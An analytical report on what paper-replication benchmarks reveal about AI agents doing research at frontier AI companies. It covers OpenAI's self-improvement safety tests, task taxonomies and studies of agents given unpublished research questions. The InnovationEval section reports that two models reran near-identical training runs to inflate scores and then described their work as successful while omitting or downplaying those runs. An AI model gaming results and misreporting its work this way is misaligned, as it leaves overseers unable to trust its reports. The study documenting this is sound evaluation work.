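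To reweight a score, readers need each paper's result and the number of papers each filter removed. Chen and colleagues give a score for every PaperBench paper, so readers can see that GPT-5.5 does poorly on reinforcement learning. RECLAIM reports the number of papers left at each stage and provides logs of the agents' attempts.

Error margins should cover the choice of papers as well as random variation between runs. Starace and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% a standard error of 0.8 points, which is too small to include the differences between papers. If the 20 papers were a random sample of a larger set, the variation in GPT-5.5's scores from paper to paper would give its average a standard error of about 3.7 points.

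If the builders change tasks or grades after seeing the agents' answers, they should publish both the original and revised scores, as CORE-Bench's leaderboard does with 78% and 95%. Developers should disclose whether they trained the model on replication tasks and, if so, on which papers. A report should also list the kinds of research that the benchmark's filters removed completely, because reweighting the results can't show how an agent would do on them.

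## What a replication score says about work at frontier AI companies

People who apply replication scores to frontier AI companies reason that agents replicate conference papers well, that the work in those papers resembles the companies' research, and that agents can therefore do much of the companies' research.

So far, agents replicate papers well mainly when they have the original code. The best ones make almost no mistakes on CORE-Bench, which supplies the code, but the highest full PaperBench score in the previous section, where agents work without it, was about 34%. Some of the companies' research resembles conference papers, and some doesn't. Using replication scores to predict how well agents would do that research also relies on the usually unstated assumption that an agent able to repeat a piece of research could have done it before anyone knew the answer.

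### How OpenAI's safety tests changed

Starace and colleagues offered PaperBench as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frameworks set capability thresholds, and the companies test new models to see whether they have crossed one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer.

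OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 fell short of this threshold after running four tests, including PaperBench. It used only ten of the 20 papers, all of which need less than 10 GB of outside data, and the agent couldn't browse the web. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex also lists a ten-paper version. By the time of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, PaperBench had gone:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
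|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (ten papers) | Replicate a conference paper without the authors' code | Yes | No |
| MLE-Bench | Win at least a bronze medal in data science competitions | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI PRs | Make a code change that an OpenAI employee once made | Yes | No |
| Monorepo-Bench | Make changes of this kind in a large internal codebase | No | Yes |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Find the cause of a problem that delayed an OpenAI project | Yes | Yes |

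Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the change makes sense, because with a test made from the company's own code changes, no one has to argue that conference papers resemble company work. But these code changes are also filtered. Employees had already decided that each one was worth making, and an automatic test had to be able to check it. Outsiders also can't run these tests, as they can PaperBench.

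OpenAI-Proof Q&A covers work that conference papers almost never describe. It has 20 problems from OpenAI's research and engineering, such as strange readings during training or an unexplained drop in performance. Each took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code, logs and experiment data from the time. The best score in the GPT-5.2 card was 8%, or fewer than two problems. The best score in the GPT-5.4 card was also 8%, but from a different model.

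Later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, have also stayed below their companies' thresholds. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's machine learning research thresholds as not reached.

### What research staff do all day

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides research at a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be much help. Epoch AI compiled its own list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

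The table compares the six categories with conference papers and the replication tasks made from them:

| Category | Work at a company | In a conference paper | In a replication task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to start, continue and fund | The final choice, seldom the alternatives | Divide up a fixed budget |
| Design | Come up with research ideas and engineering plans | The method | Fill gaps in the description |
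| Build | Write code and make data sets | Often the code, sometimes new data | Write or repair code |
| Run | Carry out training and tests, look after hardware, serve users | The settings, and sometimes the hardware | Run small experiments |
| Analyse | Interpret experiments, models, products in use and outside work | Results and an explanation | Compare results with the paper's |
| Communicate | Share findings, feedback and decisions | The paper itself | Sometimes write a short report |

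Replication tasks most resemble work at frontier AI companies in "Build" and least resemble it in "Decide". In "Run", the difference is mainly scale. Epoch AI's "Run" tasks include watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working. An agent with one machine has little chance to do either, and the largest RECLAIM task has less than a millionth of the compute of the largest known training run.

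The OpenRSI Index, an early-stage benchmark, takes its tasks from open model-development projects to reduce this difference. One of its sample tasks, on pretraining models of up to about 2.5 billion parameters, needs 18,432 H100-hours per run. That is 192 times RECLAIM's cap and would cost about $37,000 at $2 an hour. Under the earlier compute estimate's assumptions, the largest known training run still used about 19,000 times as much compute.

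OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a rare account of how a frontier company divides this work between people and agents. It sorts OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

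The agents are therefore used most for the work that replication tasks test best. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them. Agents also spend much of their time in CORE-Bench and RECLAIM fixing broken experiments, so a high score there is reasonable evidence that an agent could help with this part of the job.

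The small share of planning in the agents' output is a poor measure of how much planning matters. OpenAI counted the output in tokens, the pieces of words that language models produce, and canceling a training run takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for one.

Suppose agents became extremely good at the parts that replication tests. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, point out that the rest of the work would then limit how fast research could go. They refer to Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science:

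overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that agents speed up and s is how many times faster they make it. If agents did half the work 100 times faster, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. If they did 90% of it 100 times faster, the speed-up would be about nine. The formula assumes that people take as long as before over everything else and can't do it at the same time as the agents' work. OpenAI likewise expects research progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

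### Inventing a method that already existed

Two studies in 2026 tested whether agents can do research without being given the answer. One of them, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), describes InnovationEval, a test that Epoch AI built around a single recent paper. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

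GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen this paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and asked it for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the models' improvements with SDPO's.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out improvements that came from rerunning the same experiment. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

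Both models wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). It mentioned these runs only in passing in its report, and Sol left its own out.

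Epoch AI also tested how exposure to SDPO affected models' results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that was probably trained on the paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1, which was probably trained on it too, started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the paper's score.

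The trial in which Fable 5 was given the paper's text is close to a replication task. Fable 5 still fell short of SDPO, so lacking the idea can't fully explain its failure without the paper. Carrying out a method is evidently also a bottleneck, which means a poor replication score is some evidence about an agent's chances of doing original research. However, this evidence comes from a single method, and Epoch AI asked for a better score, which isn't quite the same as asking for a faithful copy.

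### Two questions from unpublished papers

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), took research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One question is how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other is how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle.

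Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of credit for language models, plus GPUs and full web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who ran the original studies then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changing data 1 out of 6. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of human submissions, so a rejection alone wouldn't prove much, but these scores are far below borderline.

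The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and wrote a script to reproduce their results. People had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the agents' scaffold. Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. An agent that could do this might well score respectably on a replication benchmark.

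Both agents made poor decisions about what to do next. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it had some encouraging results from one and ignored the other two. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

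The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their drafts. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient about early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. The agents finished with more than half of their language model credit unspent.

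Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. But two questions is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favored their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence their research. They want people who disagree with them on the core team in future.

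Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' goals may explain the difference, since an agent that has to raise a score can benefit from a lucky run more easily than one that has to convince an expert. Differences between the models could equally explain it.

### What changes when the answer is hidden

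Epoch AI's task came from a recent machine learning paper, and the questions in the shadow evaluations came from NeurIPS submissions, so both draw on much the same sort of research as a replication benchmark. The main difference is what the agents had to work out for themselves.

Without a published result, an agent has to decide whether a disappointing experiment was caused by a bug or a bad idea, and how many failures justify abandoning the idea. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on promising ideas after weak tests. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, which works, after several failed experiments.

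Knowing when to stop is also harder in new research, because the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. In a replication, the published paper already shows which experiments to run and how they should turn out. The agent working on personas treated a small set of hand-picked examples as enough evidence, and its reviewer disagreed.

The standards of success also differ. A replication succeeds if it reproduces an existing result, whereas a conference paper needs a new one that interests other researchers. We therefore can't tell from the rejected papers how much of the difficulty came from hiding the answer. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same unpublished question twice, once with the authors' method and once without, and measure both attempts the same way. Epoch AI's trial with Fable 5 comes close to this design.

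Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their work is as open-ended as this. Kirgis and colleagues note that some frontier development may consist mostly of raising well-defined scores, such as how fast a model runs. Kapoor and Narayanan think agents are already speeding up such work but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. FrontierCS 2, where agents try to beat the authors' code, is probably a better guide to this kind of work than replication.

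Both studies also used models that are weaker than today's. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models of a year ago would have, so the 15% could soon be out of date. The differences between the tasks will remain even if agents become good at all of them.

### What a low score leaves open

A low replication score is weak evidence that an agent would be of little use to a company. Replication benchmarks make an agent work alone from start to finish, whereas a company can give it part of the job and correct its mistakes. OpenAI estimated how long its researchers' requests to agents would have taken a person. In the six months before its report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Many of these might have counted as failures on a benchmark.

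The company's agents also have advantages that have little to do with research ability. They work in a codebase that already runs on the company's computers, so they avoid many of the installation problems that agents had in RECLAIM. They can ask the person in charge what an ambiguous instruction means, while an agent replicating an unclear paper usually has to guess.

Companies can also afford to spend more. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while each attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12. The $600 covers many tasks, but it suggests that a company can put much more effort into getting an answer.

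In OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company made these measurements itself and regards them as preliminary. But it would be hard to predict from a PaperBench score of 34% that agents would already be doing this much.

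For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers about which parts of their work AI could take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most predicted that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research. OpenAI's researchers now run more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company's supply of chips has also grown, so agents are not the only cause of the increase.

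A low score is better evidence against the stronger claim that an agent could take over whole projects without supervision. An agent that often runs the wrong experiment, as several did in RECLAIM, would need someone to check its work. But a reader should first find out how many failures came from faulty targets, missing software or a tight budget.

### University methods inside company models

Conference papers have sometimes supplied methods that companies use on a large scale. FlashAttention, which a team mostly at Stanford University published in 2022, speeds up the attention calculation in language models. It does the calculation in blocks small enough to fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time moving data. The widely used PyTorch library added it the following year.

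Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another Stanford method, came out in 2023. It trains a language model directly on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, whereas earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict people's preferences. DPO's inventors tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Meta later used it for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. DPO is also the training method in the study of toxic text included in PaperBench.

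Both methods started with experiments that a well-equipped university group could afford. Small experiments can therefore lead to methods that matter at a frontier company, and the skills needed to replicate them are useful there. To adopt a method like DPO, someone has to read the paper, write the code and check that it works before trying it on a bigger model. An agent that replicates papers reliably could do most of this, and a company could then try many more published ideas than its staff have time for.

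However, these are two of the best-known successes of recent years, so they don't show how often companies adopt academic methods. A replication score also can't show whether an agent would have picked DPO out of the thousands of papers published that year, or noticed if DPO stopped working at a larger scale.

Company researchers may take little notice of these papers anyway. In August 2026, 机器之心 reported that an unnamed OpenAI researcher had said people at frontier labs hardly read papers from the big conferences any more because so many exaggerate or fake their results. The remark followed an argument on social media about an ICLR paper with suspiciously good results. It is one person's view, expressed in irritation and reported second-hand, so it is poor evidence of what thousands of researchers at several companies read.

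If the remark is broadly true, it weakens the argument from FlashAttention and DPO, since companies can't adopt methods that nobody there has read about. It has less bearing on whether the work is similar, because a researcher who distrusts a paper's results may still write the same kind of code and run the same kind of experiment. Distrust even makes replication more valuable, since someone has to find out which published methods work.

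机器之心 also points out that frontier labs still judge applicants largely by their conference papers. The labs evidently believe someone who has written good papers is likely to do good research for them. But those applicants had to find a question and decide which ideas to drop before they could publish, and an agent that replicates their papers skips both steps.
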